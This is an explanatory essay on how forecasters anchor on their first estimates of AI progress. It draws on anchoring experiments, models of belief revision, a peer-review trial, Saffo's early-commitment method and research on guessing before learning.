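# Anchoring on First Estimates in AI Forecasting

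## First estimates and why they may stick

Anchoring on a first estimate is the tendency of forecasters to keep their later forecasts close to their first one. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with questions that had known answers. It matters for artificial intelligence because people who forecast AI usually do so more than once, giving a new date or probability after they read more, hear what others think and see new systems released. The first number may make their later forecasts better or worse, and people who run, join or judge forecasting exercises need to know which.

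Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them, including his own, had predicted too little. Those forecasters needed to revise their estimates substantially, and sticking to their first numbers would have made them less accurate.

### What an AI forecast is

An AI forecast is a numerical prediction about future AI systems. Often the number is a median year. A forecaster whose median year for a milestone is 2050 thinks there is a 50% chance it will happen by then and a 50% chance it will happen later or never. The median year need not be the most likely year, and a forecaster can have great confidence in it or almost none. Other forecasters give the probability that an event will happen by a certain date (say 30% by 2035), or predict the score that the best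 system will reach by a certain date on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey the institute ran in April and May, contains examples of all of these. One milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The experts' median year for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050.

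The supposition changes what the date means. A forecaster who holds exactly those figures gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so 2050 is not their unconditional median year. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same supposition, which works out at 60%, so the unconditional median falls in the later 2050s. Anyone comparing a first estimate with a revised one needs to check that both are conditional or both are unconditional. Mixing the two here would show a shift of seven or eight years even if no forecaster had changed their view.

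Benchmark forecasts have the advantage that they can soon be checked. The institute's panel also predicted the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation organisation METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. Panelists who answered that week therefore had different evidence from those who answered in April.

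An elicitation is a set procedure for getting numerical judgments from people, and a round is one occasion on which the same people answer the same question. Many elicitations have a single round. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, for instance, covers a survey in which participants predicted scores on five benchmarks once, and researchers later checked the answers against the results. In longer exercises, organisers question the same people again, perhaps after showing them new evidence or the group's answers. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people can revise whenever they like. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, also includes mathematical models and trend extrapolation among the ways of forecasting AI. Those methods still need uncertain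 inputs chosen by people, who also have first estimates.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2023 as in 2022, but the 2023 group was much larger and mostly new. The results show that opinion in the field moved, but not how far any one researcher moved from an earlier answer. Measuring that would take a second round with the same respondents.

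The form of the question also affects the estimate. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely a milestone was within fixed periods of 10, 20 and 50 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% that the milestone had happened. In principle both forms measure the same belief, but for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. The researchers did not know which form was more accurate and gave the two equal weight. Someone who answers one form in the spring and the other in the autumn may therefore seem to have changed their mind a lot when only the wording changed.

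Organisers then have to combine many answers into one. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group's figure is the median of the individual medians. If five people give 2030, 2035, 2040, 2055 and 2070, the group's figure is 2040, and it stays at 2040 even if the last two make big revisions, to 2045 and 2050. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so such revisions would change the group's result. An analyst needs the individual answers to see whether first estimates stick.

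Much of the evidence on forecasting comes from superforecasters, people chosen for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most superforecasters on the institute's panel earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of one large tournament, and the rest through strong results on a public forecasting site. Their advantage on geopolitical questions lasted several years, but it did not carry over to recent AI progress, which Todd found they underestimated more than AI experts did.

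The usual measure of error for probability forecasts is the Brier score, in which lower is better. The scorer writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts the forecast from that number, squares the result, and averages over all the questions. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score is of limited use for long-range AI forecasts because nobody can score "40% by 2050" before 2050, unless the event happens sooner.

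### From first estimate to lock-in

A first estimate is the number, date or probability that a forecaster gives before seeing most of the evidence or other people's answers. Early commitment means writing down or saying that estimate before going through the evidence. An organiser who collects everyone's median year before handing out the reading is asking for early commitment.

An anchor is a starting number that pulls later estimates towards itself. The idea goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which noted that the starting value may come from the wording of the problem or from a person's own partial calculation. In AI forecasting, the anchor can be last year's median, shown at the start of a survey, or a forecaster's own first guess of 2050, jotted down after a minute's thought.

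Insufficient adjustment means moving from a starting number in the right direction but less far than the evidence supports. Epley and Gilovich found it even when people had produced the starting number themselves, in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006). The term describes a single adjustment, while lock-in is a state that can follow, in which the forecaster's later estimates stay closer to the first one than the evidence warrants. A forecaster who adjusts too little in June but makes up the difference in July has no lock-in worth worrying about.

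### A simple model of revision

One line of arithmetic captures the idea:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (what the evidence supports − old estimate)

"What the evidence supports" is the answer a careful person would reach from everything now known, including whatever lay behind the first estimate. In one revision, the forecaster moves some fraction *a* of the distance from the current estimate to that answer, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full distance).

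Suppose a forecaster's first guess for a milestone is 2050, the evidence supports 2035, and *a* is 0.4. The gap is 15 years, and 0.4 of that is 6, so the forecast in round two is 2044. The gap is now 9 years, and the next revision closes 3.6 of them, giving about 2040. A third revision gives about 2038. The first guess has less influence after each revision, but the forecast is still about three years later than the evidence supports, even though the evidence has not changed.

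| Estimate | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.4 | *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |
| After one revision | 2047 | 2044 | 2038 |
| After two | 2045 | 2040 | 2036 |
| After three | 2043 | 2038 | 2035 |

After *n* revisions, the remaining error is (1 − *a*)ⁿ times the original error. At *a* = 0.4, the forecaster needs six revisions to come within a year of 2035. That takes half a year if the forecasts are revised monthly and six years, a very long time in AI, if they are revised annually.

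Evidence about AI also usually changes between rounds. If the date it supports moves two years earlier every round and *a* stays at 0.4, the forecaster's lag settles at *d*(1 − *a*)/*a*, where *d* is the movement per round. Here that is 2 × 0.6/0.4, or three years. The forecaster revises in the right direction every time, by two years a round in the long run, but never catches up. Someone who saw only the steady revisions might think the forecaster was open-minded.

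The same formula works for probabilities, and the Brier score can measure the error that a partial revision leaves. If the first estimate is 20%, the evidence supports 60%, and *a* is again 0.4, the revised forecast is 36%. If 60% is right, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24, because the outcome still depends on chance. The 36% forecast has an expected score of about 0.30, and the original 20% would have had 0.40. The avoidable error is the square of the remaining gap, so the partial revision has already removed most of it. An organiser who gets people to revise part of the way therefore helps more than the size of the remaining gap suggests.

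Real forecasters do not have a constant *a*. They may ignore ten small developments and then revise their estimate sharply. The model is useful mainly for defining "too little", which depends entirely on what the evidence supports, and nobody observes that directly.

### Lock-in and justified confidence

A forecaster who barely moves may have been right to start with. Two people could both say 2050 in the first round, see a new trend that by itself suggests 2035, and answer 2047 in the second round, but for different reasons.

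The first forecaster had studied the matter for years, and the guess of 2050 was good to within about 5 years either way. The trend, which points to 2035, is good to within about 10. When two independent estimates have bell-shaped errors, the standard rule is to weight each by one over the square of its typical error. The weights here are 1/25 and 1/100, so 2050 gets 80% of the total and 2035 gets 20%, and the result is 2047. This forecaster has moved exactly as far as the evidence supports, so *a* in the formula is 1.

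The second person guessed 2050 on the spot, with a typical error of 10 years, and then saw a trend with a typical error of 5. This reverses the weights, and all the evidence together now supports 2038. This person moved only to 2047, which is 3 of the 12 years, so *a* is 0.25. If this under-adjustment continues, it is lock-in.

The weight on own estimate is the share of a revised answer that comes from the forecaster's earlier answer, with the rest coming from new information. Both people in the example put 80% weight on their own estimates, which was right for one of them and four times too much for the other. We therefore can't tell whether a high weight is a mistake without working out what it should have been, which requires some idea of how good the first estimate and the new information are.

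Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured discussion. One or both groups may have been anchored on their first estimates, or each may have heard arguments that gave it little reason to move. The continued disagreement is consistent with both explanations.

### The case for an early guess and the case against

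People who favour early commitment argue that a guess speeds learning. In Educom Review's *Paul Saffo Interview* (1998), the forecaster Paul Saffo described a method of making the best estimate possible with the information available, then systematically trying to prove it wrong. A written estimate gives the forecaster something to test and makes it easier to see which evidence would count against it.

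The opposing claim is that the early number distorts what follows. Forecasters move away from it too little, as in the worked example, and they may also look for evidence that fits it. Then even a forecaster with an *a* of 1 ends up too near the first guess, because that guess has already skewed the evidence they gathered. Saffo thought most people were bad at the second half of his method. He said they take forever to form an opinion, then cling to it and reject whatever doesn't agree.

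## What a first estimate costs

The case against early commitment rests mainly on laboratory experiments, and the two best known come from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper. In one, participants watched an experimenter spin a wheel of fortune that gave a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. The number had nothing to do with the United Nations, yet a 55-point difference in it produced a 20-point difference in the estimates.

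In the other experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little. The first four numbers multiply to 24 in ascending order and 1,680 in descending order, so the students who began with 8 had a much higher partial result to adjust from.

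The multiplication task is closer to AI forecasting than the wheel is, because the students came up with their own anchor and it was relevant to the answer. Forecasters are in a similar position, but have weeks rather than seconds to improve their first number.

### Why the number sticks

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations, and they disagree about what would help.

One explanation for anchoring is that people move away from the anchor until they reach an answer that seems plausible, and then stop. Epley and Gilovich developed this account for anchors that people think of themselves. Someone asked when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and try slightly later years until one sounds right. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), people who described their reasoning aloud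 mentioned adjusting only when they had come up with the anchor themselves.

Suppose a forecaster thinks any year from 2032 to 2043 is plausible for some milestone, and adjusts a first estimate only until it falls in that range. They stop at 2043 if they start from 2050 and at 2032 if they start from 2028. These answers are 11 years apart, although the forecaster's beliefs about AI are the same.

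On this account, a forecaster revises an estimate only once it falls outside the range they find plausible. Suppose that range was 2035 to 2070 when they wrote down 2050, and new evidence shifts it to 2030 to 2055. They would leave 2050 alone because it still sounds right, even though it is now near the late end of the range. To an observer, this would look like a long period of stubbornness followed by a jump.

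Another explanation is selective recall. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, pointed out that anchors work even when they are already plausible, which adjustment to the edge of a range of plausible values cannot explain. They thought that a person asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles imagines a river of about that length and looks for facts that fit, such as the distance from the north of the United States to the south. Those facts are still fresh when the person estimates the length, so the estimate is high. With an anchor of 200 miles, the person thinks of Louisiana instead.

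They tested this on 32 students. Some first said whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others did the same with 25 metres. They then estimated either its height or its width. Half of the students answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. When both questions were about the same dimension, the estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When the dimension changed, they differed by only 0.24. If the number alone had caused the effect, it should have pulled width estimates about as strongly as height estimates.

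If the theory is right, an AI forecaster who writes down 2050 might start thinking of failed predictions and chip shortages, and still have these in mind at the next round. But the experiment had only eight people in each condition. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, consider the theory falsified, partly because other researchers failed to replicate one of its key results.

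The third explanation is that thinking takes time. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, modelled a person who improves an estimate by considering small changes one at a time. As *Pause before action* describes the model, the person is more likely to accept a change the more probable the new value is relative to the current one. Because each step takes time, someone who values their time will stop before the starting point has lost its influence, and they may be right to do so.

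In a simple model of revision, each hour of work closes a fifth of the remaining gap between a first guess of 2050 and the 2035 that the evidence supports. The first hour improves the forecast by 3 years, the second by 2.4 and the sixth by just under 1. A forecaster who keeps working only while each hour improves the forecast by at least a year stops after five hours, at about 2040. One who accepts an improvement of half a year stops after nine, at about 2037. Both dates are still later than the evidence supports, though neither forecaster has made a mistake by their own standards.

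| Explanation | Paying for accuracy | Warning people about anchoring | Allowing more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stop at the first plausible answer | Helps if they know which way to move | Helps if it keeps them going | Helps |
| Facts that fit the anchor come to mind | Makes little difference | Makes little difference | Makes little difference |
| Thinking is costly | Helps, because errors cost more | Helps if they think for longer | Helps, because thinking costs less |

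### Incentives, warnings and effort

Paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, and it mostly failed to in later ones. Many researchers took this as evidence that people don't adjust from anchors provided by someone else. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) found instead that payment failed because people often don't know whether to adjust up or down.

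Their example is the number of hairs on a buffalo, with an anchor of 500,000. You might guess that the true number is higher and say 520,000. If somebody then offers you money for accuracy, you have no particular reason to go higher, and you may worry that you went the wrong way and move back towards 500,000. If the anchor were 10 hairs, you would know the true number was higher, and the money would be a reason to adjust further. In their experiments, motivating people to be accurate moved estimates further from the anchor when people were sure of the direction, whether the anchor was their own or the experimenter's.

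Forecasters can be in either position. After a year in which AI systems beat most predictions, someone with an old estimate of 2050 knows that the evidence points to an earlier date, so extra effort should move them further from 2050. When the evidence is mixed, a prize for accuracy may lead people to think harder but return to their original estimates.

The evidence that warnings reduce anchoring is weaker. Epley and Gilovich reported that warnings, distraction and how much a person enjoys hard thinking all affected how far people moved from anchors they had generated themselves. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated those studies with 653 participants in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*. They found robust anchoring, but none of the three factors changed it, whether participants generated the anchor or the experimenters provided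 it.

If people adjust step by step from an anchor, those in a hurry should stop closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper with four studies. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either twice or half the true figure, and some of them had only about two minutes for 30 rivers. Estimates after high hints averaged 1,567 km longer than estimates after low ones, but the effect was not significantly larger in the hurried group. In another study, with 368 people, a seven-second limit cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds and left the anchoring effect about the same. Across all four studies, with 898 people, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

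They concluded that psychologists should discard the current version of the step-by-step account. They suspect that people may move back towards the anchor as well as away from it, so more time would not necessarily take them further from it. However, the experimenters supplied all the anchors in these studies, nobody was paid for accuracy, and most of the time limits were only seconds long. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether an extra afternoon of reading would move forecasters further from their own first estimates. In *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2017), Lieder and colleagues found that people relied more on their starting number when time cost more, but their task was unusual and is hard to compare with standard anchoring experiments.

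Anchoring replicates well in its classic form, where people see a number and then write down an estimate. But in the same four studies, it disappeared when people had to choose between two answers and was inconsistent when they marked a position on a visual scale. Methods of reducing anchoring have replicated less well, so a paragraph about it at the top of a survey is unlikely to help much.

Knowing the subject seems to protect people better. In a review of earlier work, Lieder and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who knew a lot about the quantity were immune to anchoring, while others were not. In another, on house prices, expertise reduced anchoring but did not eliminate it. Even specialists are very uncertain about much of what AI forecasting covers, so they may have less protection than their expertise suggests.

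### Peer reviewers revising their scores

A forecaster's first estimate differs somewhat from all of these anchors. According to *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), the self-generated anchors that make people adjust are numbers they know to be wrong but close to the right answer, such as 1776 for the year Washington became president. But a forecaster's first estimate was their best answer when they gave it.

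*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with that kind of anchor. The 108 participants, all PhD students or PhD holders with a recent computer science publication, each reviewed a paper during a 30-minute video call. Liu and colleagues had invented the paper, which described a tool for spotting untrustworthy products on shopping sites. Its main result was an animated chart. The control group saw the working animation, which showed the tool improving a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the rating rose only to 2.23.

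After the second group had submitted their scores and a sentence justifying each category, the experimenter pretended to notice a technical fault, asked them to reload the page, and invited them to revise their scores. The experimenter blamed the technology because reviewers who thought the authors were at fault might have kept their scores low to punish carelessness, which is not anchoring. Once the fault was corrected, both groups had seen the same paper, so any remaining difference between their scores would suggest that the second group had anchored on its first scores.

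| Average score | Before the correction | After the correction | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| How well the evidence supports the conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring. The reviewers closed the whole gap on the evidence score and about three-quarters of the gap on the overall score, which would be an *a* of 0.75 in the model of revision.

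The result for the evidence score is more convincing than the one for the overall score. Before the correction, a randomly chosen control reviewer had a 64% chance of giving a higher evidence score than a randomly chosen reviewer from the other group, counting ties as half. Afterwards the chance was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 59%. For the overall score, it fell from 59% to 50%, but the interval after the correction was 40% to 61%. That interval still includes 59%, so the trial can't rule out substantial anchoring on the overall score.

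Only 15 of the 54 reviewers who saw the correction changed their overall score. But the frozen chart had lowered the average overall score by only half a point, so most reviewers probably had little to correct. Similarly, when most of a forecasting panel submit the same number twice, they aren't necessarily anchored on it.

The reviewers' confidence may also matter. Among those who said they were at least fairly confident, the average overall score after the correction was 6.00 in both groups. Among the less confident, it was 5.62, against 6.15 for controls. Each group had only 13 less confident reviewers, so the difference could easily be chance, but it fits the older finding that uncertain people anchor more.

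The trial shows that professionals can revise a written judgement almost at once when they learn of a clear numerical error that nobody is to blame for. Forecasters seldom get such an unambiguous correction, because people can disagree about what a disappointing product launch or a surprising benchmark result means. Real peer review is also less clear-cut than the trial. Liu and colleagues cite figures from one large conference in 2016, where fewer than 10% of review scores changed after authors replied, either because of anchoring or because the replies were weak.

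In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) ran online experiments that paid participants for accuracy. After a correction, false numbers had little or no effect on beliefs, but false stories still had a substantial effect. The frozen chart was a false number. If this carries over to forecasting, a person who wrote "2050, because progress will soon stall for lack of data" might find the estimate harder to give up than one who wrote only "2050".

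### Moving too little and moving too far

Anchoring experiments suggest that people revise their estimates too little, and so does older research on how people learn from evidence. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards studied this tendency, which he called conservatism, using bags of poker chips. Suppose one bag has 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another has the reverse. An experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and 8 of them are red. Most people say there is a 70% or 80% chance that this is the mostly red bag. The correct answer is 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four extra reds multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30.

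Many later experiments agreed with Edwards, but they left out very weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) notes that a survey of the field listed more than 500 comparable experimental conditions, none of which used evidence weaker than a chip from a bag with a 60/40 split. The researchers gave 500 people single pieces of evidence of 16 different strengths. People underreacted to strong evidence, as before, but overreacted to weak evidence. The switch came at evidence that should move a person from 50% to 64%. People treated the very weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

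Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the odds that the evidence supports. The formula gives these beliefs for a person who starts at 50%:

| What the evidence supports | What people conclude |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 83% |

The errors on weak evidence look small, but they matter when weak evidence arrives every day. The researchers also found that people underreact to the number of signals. A forecaster might therefore overreact to each minor AI announcement but underreact to a year of them.

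They found the same pattern in real markets. Prices in a sports prediction market moved too much when the end of the event was far off and too little near the end, and the same was broadly true of options on the S&P 500 share index. Early price movements are reactions to weak signals, because news is usually weak evidence about a distant outcome. By analogy, people may revise a forecast for 2040 too readily after each new model, and a forecast for next month too little when strong evidence comes in. The analogy is loose, though, because a market price comes from many traders with money at stake, while a survey answer comes from one person who may pay no attention for months.

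The wording of the question matters as well. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, Econometrica, July 2026) compared two kinds of question about the same evidence. Participants saw one month's share price growth for a fictional firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with a lot of random variation around both. Participants then answered one question at a time, either how likely the firm was to be good or how much its price would grow the next month.

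The answers should be the same number, because if a firm has a 67% chance of being good, its expected growth is 67% of 100 plus 33% of 0, which is 67. The correct answer is 67 when half of all firms are good, one month's growth is 120, and the random variation has a standard deviation of 100.

In the 2024 working paper, Fan and colleagues report that 61% of answers about the firm's type moved too little and 24% moved too far. For next month's growth, 40% moved too little and 54% moved too far. Thirty percent of the answers about type were identical to the starting probability. Among the growth forecasts, 20% were exactly 100 or 0, as if the participant were certain of the firm's type, and another 12% repeated the latest month's figure, which would be 120 in the example.

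Participants could do the arithmetic that links the two questions. Showing them their own answers about the firm while they made the forecast hardly changed the gap. Fan and colleagues think people rely on whichever number in front of them looks most like the kind of answer they are asked for. A growth figure looks like a growth forecast, and an earlier probability looks like a new one. In a 2022 draft, they reworded the forecasting question to make it look less like the figures on the screen, and the gap disappeared.

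This seems to conflict with the finding that people overreact to weak evidence, since "is the firm good?" is the same sort of question that Augenblick and colleagues asked. The results may differ because the evidence here was stronger. An average month for a good firm supported a probability of between 62% and 88%, depending on how much growth varied, which is mostly above the point where people begin to underreact.

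"Is AI progress accelerating?" is a question about a hidden state, like the type of firm, so a forecaster has to infer the answer from many results. The experiments suggest that people will stay too close to their earlier view when the evidence is strong, although a single ambiguous result may move them too much. An organiser who asks this question in every round should watch for lock-in, especially among people who gave a firm "no" at the start.

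The question "What will the best score on this benchmark be in December?" asks for an outcome, and the obvious starting point is the latest score, which the forecaster can see. In the experiment, starting from the latest figure led people to overreact, because each month's growth varied randomly around a fixed average, so an unusually high month was little help in predicting the next. The same habit could have the opposite effect in AI forecasting, because a benchmark record cannot fall and the records on most AI benchmarks have kept rising. A forecaster who stays near the latest score will therefore predict too little progress.

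## What a first estimate gains

The case for early commitment is about what having a number leads people to do next, whereas anchoring experiments measure how far they move from it. The best-known advocate of early commitment is Paul Saffo, who in the 1990s was a director at the Institute for the Future, a consultancy that forecast technology for large companies and government agencies. He sketched his method in a 1998 interview with Educom Review and explained the reasoning behind it in *Strong Opinions weakly held* (Saffo, 2008).

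### Saffo's argument

Saffo started from the fact that a forecaster never has complete information about the future, so anyone who waits for it will never forecast. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't follow that a forecaster should commit to an estimate at the start. A forecaster could read for two days, accept that the reading is incomplete, and then write down a number.

Making a tentative forecast early gives forecasters a better idea of what evidence to look for. For example, someone who predicts that a milestone will arrive in 2050 because they expect a chip shortage can look for evidence against that estimate, such as signs that new systems need far less computing power.

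Saffo also thought that refuting one forecast leads to the next. If the forecaster finds that computing needs are falling, the chip argument fails. The revised estimate might be 2040, for a new reason that the forecaster can then try to refute. Saffo thought a few such cycles would produce a useful forecast faster than an exhaustive search, even if the early attempts were "lousy".

In the simple model of revision, the forecaster who closed 40% of the gap each time needed six revisions to come within a year of what the evidence supported, which takes three days at two revisions a day. Revising often can therefore make up for revising too little, provided the forecaster looks for faults in the estimate each time. If they mostly recall facts that fit the first number, as one explanation of anchoring predicts, six rounds of reading may leave their estimate near 2050 and make them more confident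 in it.

It also helps to know which part of a forecast to challenge. In the interview, Saffo recalled that pundits in the mid-1980s correctly expected the public to start using hypertext. They thought it would come on CD-ROMs, but it came through the World Wide Web. He concluded that forecasters should make clear which parts of a forecast are uncertain. For example, someone may be fairly sure that AI will automate most office work but have little idea when, and evidence against their date need not be evidence against the automation itself.

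Saffo was describing his own practice. He reported no scores and did not compare himself with forecasters who waited. Most of his work looked three to ten years ahead, so his experience is a weaker guide to questions about the 2040s.

### Can people hold a strong opinion weakly?

The business writer Cedric Chin used Saffo's method between 2013 and 2016 and then gave it up. In Commoncog's *‘Strong Opinions, Weakly Held’ Doesn't Work That Well*, he complained that the method doesn't tell people when to change their minds. His example is a company that decides to sell to one part of the market for self-service checkouts. Over a few months, its managers notice small signs that many competitors have had the same idea, such as a rival's brochure on a client's table, but no single sign is enough to make them drop the plan.

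Chin thought most people find it very hard to switch from one strong opinion to another. He also saw people use Saffo's slogan to justify loudly defending bad opinions. He recommended attaching a probability to a claim that people can check by a certain date. A manager who is 70% confident in a market can drop to 65% after seeing the brochure without abandoning the plan.

AI forecasting panels already ask for probabilities or ranges, so this objection has less force there. But panelists still have to decide how much weight to give each small sign. The experiments on weak evidence suggest they may overreact to each sign and underreact to a large number of them.

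In April 2026, Chin added a note telling readers to ignore the essay. He now thinks the method works if people commit to an opinion and also say what they expect to see if it is right. He gives his reasons in Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, which draws on a theory by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues. They think people interpret facts through a "frame", a story that explains the situation, and can't tell which facts matter without one. Experts and novices both use frames, but experts have more specific expectations about what should happen next, so they notice sooner when something else happens. In one of the theory's examples, a nurse who knew how a particular premature baby normally behaved noticed that the baby was limp and unresponsive while the monitors still looked normal. Laboratory tests later confirmed an infection.

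Chin says that in nearly all the natural settings Klein's group examined, people who delayed forming a view did worse than the experts. The research behind the theory is modest. In the main first-year study in *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), 12 military information specialists, six of them experts, read a series of situation reports one at a time. Across the three-year project, experts were much more likely than novices to ask good questions about evidence that didn't fit. But experts differ from novices in many ways besides when they commit to a view. Early commitment can also hurt professionals. Chin's essay mentions a study in which intelligence analysts often went wrong throughout an analysis when the first articles they read were misleading.

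The most direct evidence comes from *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008). In a simulated operating theatre, 39 trainee anaesthetists each treated a patient whose oxygen level kept falling. The cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube, but several other diagnoses seemed plausible at first. Rudolph recorded which diagnoses the doctors mentioned and which tests and treatments they tried.

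| What the doctors did | Number of doctors | Average number of diagnoses considered | Average number of steps tried for a diagnosis | Number who solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly acted | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Stuck to one wrong diagnosis | 11 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Jumped between diagnoses | 17 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Committed to a diagnosis and tested it | 9 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 7 |

More doctors failed by jumping between diagnoses than by sticking to one. The doctors who jumped considered the most possibilities but didn't stay with any one long enough to learn whether it was right. This supports Saffo's view that an opinion has to be strong enough to test. However, Rudolph observed these patterns rather than assigning doctors to them. Doctors who happened on the right diagnosis had more reason to continue with its treatment steps, so success may partly explain their persistence.

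Morrison and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which a doctor pays less attention to new evidence as the favourite diagnosis seems more plausible. If this effect is strong, the simulated doctor never leaves the first, wrong diagnosis. If it is weak, the doctor drops even the correct diagnosis before the tests can confirm it. At intermediate strengths, the doctor rejects three wrong diagnoses and settles on the right one. They designed the model to reproduce the patterns in the table, so it offers an explanation of the results but no further evidence for them.

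In the model, the right amount of confidence depends on how quickly evidence arrives. A doctor who runs tests quickly needs little confidence in any one diagnosis, but one who runs them slowly needs more to avoid drifting between diagnoses. Evidence about an AI milestone in 2045 arrives very slowly, so forecasters could easily drift between views or settle into one that is never tested.

Stating expectations in advance is a partial remedy. On Commoncog's forum, one reader described adding a section to decision documents on what would make the team reconsider, such as traffic above a certain level. A forecaster can do the same. Suppose a panelist in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey had written, "If the time horizon at an 80% success rate passes 3 hours before July, I will reconsider my date for AGI." METR's May measurement was just above 3 hours, so the panelist would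 have had to reconsider within weeks.

### Guessing before learning

Psychologists have run many randomised experiments on one part of Saffo's method, though none on the whole. These experiments test whether people learn more from a text or lecture if they first guess the answers to questions about it. *Guessing as a learning intervention* (St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn, 2023) is a meta-analysis of such experiments, covering about 7,900 people. In a typical experiment, one of two groups first answers questions on an unfamiliar subject, usually badly. Both groups then study the same material, which contains the answers along with much else, and take a test.

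They measured the benefit with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores in units of the typical spread of scores:

*g* = (average of guessers − average of controls) / pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3/(4*df* − 1))

Here *df* is the total number of people in the two groups minus two. The last term corrects for the fact that small experiments tend to overestimate differences. With 30 people in each group, it is 0.987, so it barely changes the result.

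Guessing helped people learn the answers to the questions they had guessed at and almost nothing else. For the material they had guessed about, *g* was 0.54 across 97 comparisons between guessers and controls. The standard deviation of test scores was typically about 18 percentage points, so this is a gain of roughly 10 points out of 100. For other material in the same text or lecture, *g* was 0.04 across 91 comparisons, which is less than one point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

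Writing an answer seems to help more than only reading the question. When participants had to guess, *g* was 0.65, compared with 0.22 when they only read the questions beforehand. Most of this comparison is between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that printing the questions at the top of a briefing will help less than also collecting answers.

The usual explanation is that a question directs people's attention, so they notice the answer when they reach it. This may be because they remember the question, or because failing to answer it made them curious. The near-zero effect on other material fits this account. So does an experiment that St. Hilaire and colleagues describe, in which people took notes on a video lecture and guessing helped only with the answers they wrote down.

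The attention account is not well tested, though. Some eye-tracking studies found that guessers spent more time on the relevant passages, and others found that they spent less. Researchers treated both results as support for the account, and St. Hilaire and colleagues rightly complain that this makes it impossible to refute.

### Feedback and wrong guesses

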